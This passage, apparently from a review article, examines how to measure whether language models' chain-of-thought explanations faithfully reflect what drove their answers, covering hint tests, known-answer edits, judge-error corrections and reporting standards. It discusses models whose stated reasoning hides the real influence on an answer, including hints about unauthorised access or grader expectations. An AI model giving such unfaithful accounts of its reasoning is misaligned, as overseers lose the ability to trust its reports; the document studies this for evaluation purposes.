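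| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

No test reliably distinguished the faithful explanation from the unfaithful one. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, but it was only slightly better than guessing. The filler test did well on fact-checking with Qwen, but with Gemma it usually picked the unfaithful explanation. On multi-step questions, no test did significantly better than guessing.

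Two other tests, simulatability and a check for whether explanations mention inserted words, scored between 0 and 0.08. These scores are far below what guessing would give, mostly because the formula gives no credit for ties. Suppose a yes-or-no test gives both explanations the same verdict in 98 of 100 pairs and rates the faithful one higher in the other two. Its diagnosticity is 0.02, although it never rated the unfaithful one higher. Zaman and Srivastava recommend tests with continuous scores, which separate more pairs. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately would also show whether a low score comes from errors or ties.

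The known answer is correct only if the edit worked, just as causal probing depends on a reliable intervention. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on a fourth task, analogies about capital cities, so the table omits that task.

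The results also depend on the editing method. In the main experiments, the researchers put the false fact in the prompt. When they changed Qwen's weights instead, the filler test's score on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and early answering's score fell from 0.75 to 0.48. The two best results in the table may therefore be better evidence about facts supplied in a prompt than about faithfulness in general.

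There are other reasons to doubt that such results carry over to ordinary models. The researchers supplied most of the explanations themselves and built each one around a single edited fact, whereas a real decision may have many unlisted causes. When Qwen wrote its own explanations for the analogy and counting tasks, it often didn't mention the edit. Sun likewise cautions that known-answer checks depend on their tasks and on how researchers constructed them. If a test fails an easy case where the edit clearly worked, that is therefore strong evidence against the test, but passing such a case is only weak evidence in its favour.

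### Human labels as a substitute

For ordinary models, some benchmarks use human labels in place of a known process. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) measures how well common tests agree with its labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On logic questions, the test of adding a mistake scored 0.12 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.30 for GPT-4o, while the early answering test scored −0.11 and 0.02. Random guesses scored −0.15 for Llama, so differences of that size may be noise.

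Low agreement between a test and the labels doesn't show which is wrong. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Wang and colleagues doubt that people know enough about a model's workings to judge faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a simpler problem with one benchmark's labels. The documentation had reversed the codes for correct and incorrect answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the results for the two groups.

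### The same reasoning under different classifiers

Even a simple hint test needs a way to decide whether an explanation credits the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied different classifiers to the 10,276 switched answers from *Lie to Me*. One classifier searched each explanation for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and, if it found none, passed the explanation to a panel of three language models. This method classified 82.6% of the explanations as faithful. *Lie to Me* reported 69.7%, using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

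| Hint | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

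Young also reports 74.4% for the phrase search alone, but the breakdown by hint implies about 82%, so that figure is unreliable.

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the 12 models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the phrases and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

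The two classifiers mostly disagree about explanations that mention a hint without presenting it as a reason for the answer. For example, a model might write that the professor suggested B, then analyse the chemistry and "also arrive at B". The phrase search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, while Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis as the reason. For the expert hint, 883 explanations were faithful according to the phrase search but unfaithful according to Sonnet, and only two were the reverse.

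Young does not say which classifier is right, and the study has no human labels to check them against. But the hint test measures whether an explanation gives the hint as a reason, so Sonnet was at least applying the right criterion. The panel also saw only the first 4,000 characters of each text, so it may have missed some later references to the hint. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range. This works best when the classifiers apply the same definition, as did the older and newer judges that gave different scores for DeepSeek-R1. If the definitions differ, each rate should have its own label.

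### How a judge's errors shift a rate

A judge with the right definition still makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the effect using two quantities. For a hint test, sensitivity is the share of explanations crediting the hint that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of the others that it correctly rejects. Then

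judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 300 of a model's 1,000 explanations credit the hint, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It correctly accepts 270 of the 300 and wrongly accepts 140 of the other 700, so the measured rate is 41% instead of 30%. For a second model with a true rate of 90%, the same judge gives a measured rate of 83%. The measured gap between the models is therefore 42 points instead of 60.

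Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model, this is (0.41 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.21 ÷ 0.7 = 0.30.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates from examples that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. The approximate standard error is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

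where *p* is the judged rate, *t* the corrected rate, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. The judge scored *n* explanations, and people labelled *m*₁ that credit the hint and *m*₀ that do not. With 100 labelled examples of each kind, the 95% interval for the first model is 21% to 39%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 38% to 44%, which is narrower but excludes the true rate.

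Comparing models is riskier, because a judge may be more accurate on one model's output than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes language models judging answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased that deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Another method, which used separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. The judge was little better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's errors for each model and making weaker claims when the judge is poor.

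These corrections fix only errors in interpreting what a text means. People can label whether a text attributes an answer to a hint, but not whether it accurately describes the model's computation.

### Variation between runs

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that evaluators should not treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness, because a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs. It adds that removing a comma can also change a prediction.

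If an evaluator runs a model once with a hint in the prompt and once without it, the answers may differ by chance. Suppose the model chooses A in 60% of runs and B in the rest, whether or not the prompt contains the hint. The two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so nearly half of such comparisons would wrongly suggest that the hint mattered. Running each version many times and comparing how often the model chooses A makes this error less likely.

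Repeated runs do not replace additional questions. Fifty runs on each of 20 questions give 1,000 outputs, but they show how the model behaves on only 20 questions. The uncertainty calculation should therefore resample whole questions, keeping each question's runs together.

An average over many runs does not show whether a particular explanation is faithful. To judge one explanation, an evaluator should keep its text fixed and repeat the experiments that test its claims.

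### Judging explanations by their use

Because of these difficulties, *From Plausible to Actionable* proposes also judging explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may be too technical to use. A doctor can also benefit from a model's arguments for and against a diagnosis, whatever led the model to write them, by checking them against the patient's records. One suggested experiment compares people's accuracy, confidence, speed and harmful mistakes with and without explanations.

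The argument is weaker when the user needs to know how the model reached its decision, for example to contest a refused loan or debug the model. The paper says that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation and that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it. But it also recommends treating self-explanations as arguments instead of faithful accounts, even though two of the uses it lists for them, auditing and contesting decisions, require more than a good argument. The proposal makes sense for advice that people can verify independently, but the paper does not test it.

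### How often papers rely on chain of thought

Barez and colleagues reviewed 1,000 papers to see how often researchers treat chain of thought as an account of a model's computation. They took the newest preprints, from April 2024 to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in the abstract. GPT-4o then sorted the papers into five levels, from making no claim about interpretability to relying on the reasoning for safety. The level depended mainly on which of a paper's claims would be false if chains of thought did not reflect the computation.

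By this standard, 18.6% of the papers relied on chain of thought in their methods and 3.1% for safety or deployment, a total of 21.7%. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), though both samples are small.

GPT-4o classified each paper using up to 12,000 characters of excerpts rather than the full text. The excerpts were chosen partly by searching for words such as "interpretability", and papers without any such words automatically went into the lowest level. When the researchers classified 100 papers by hand, their classifications were within one level of GPT-4o's in 80% of cases. They also found a false-positive rate of 14.3%, but did not report how many relevant papers GPT-4o missed.

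Most of the papers did not rely on chain of thought, so even a modest false-positive rate adds many wrong cases. If GPT-4o missed nothing, the correction above gives (0.217 − 0.143) ÷ (1 − 0.143) = 8.6%. If it missed a fifth of the relevant papers, the result is 11.3%. Both figures are rough, since they depend on a check of only 100 papers.

The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Nine of the ten disputed papers used chain of thought in their methods, for example as a reward signal, but did not explicitly claim that it made the model interpretable. GPT-4o's instructions listed rewarding individual reasoning steps as an example of reliance, so its verdicts were defensible. The 21.7% figure is probably too high an estimate of the share of papers that explicitly make the claim, but it may be closer to the share whose methods would suffer if the claim were false.

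### What to report

Readers of a published result should be able to tell which claim the evaluator tested and to repeat the test. The sample report below is invented and reuses the numbers from the judge example.

| Item | Invented specimen |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | When an expert's opinion changes the model's answer, its reasoning gives that opinion as a reason |
| Model version | "Model X", release of 1 October 2026, with its full reasoning text and default settings |
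| Inputs | 4,000 four-option exam questions in English that the model answered the same way in ten runs without a hint |
| Intervention | One added sentence saying that a professor favours a particular wrong option |
| Controls | The same sentence without an answer; 20 switches to that option, compared with 1,000 after the hint |
| Judge | "Model Y", with its full prompt published; sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 on 200 of Model X's explanations labelled by two people |
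| Result | Judged rate 41%; corrected rate 30% |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 21% to 39%, including the judge's errors; a second run of all hinted questions gave a judged rate of 43% |
| Not covered | Correct hints, hints from tools, summarised reasoning, other influences on the answer, and whether the rest of the reasoning is accurate |
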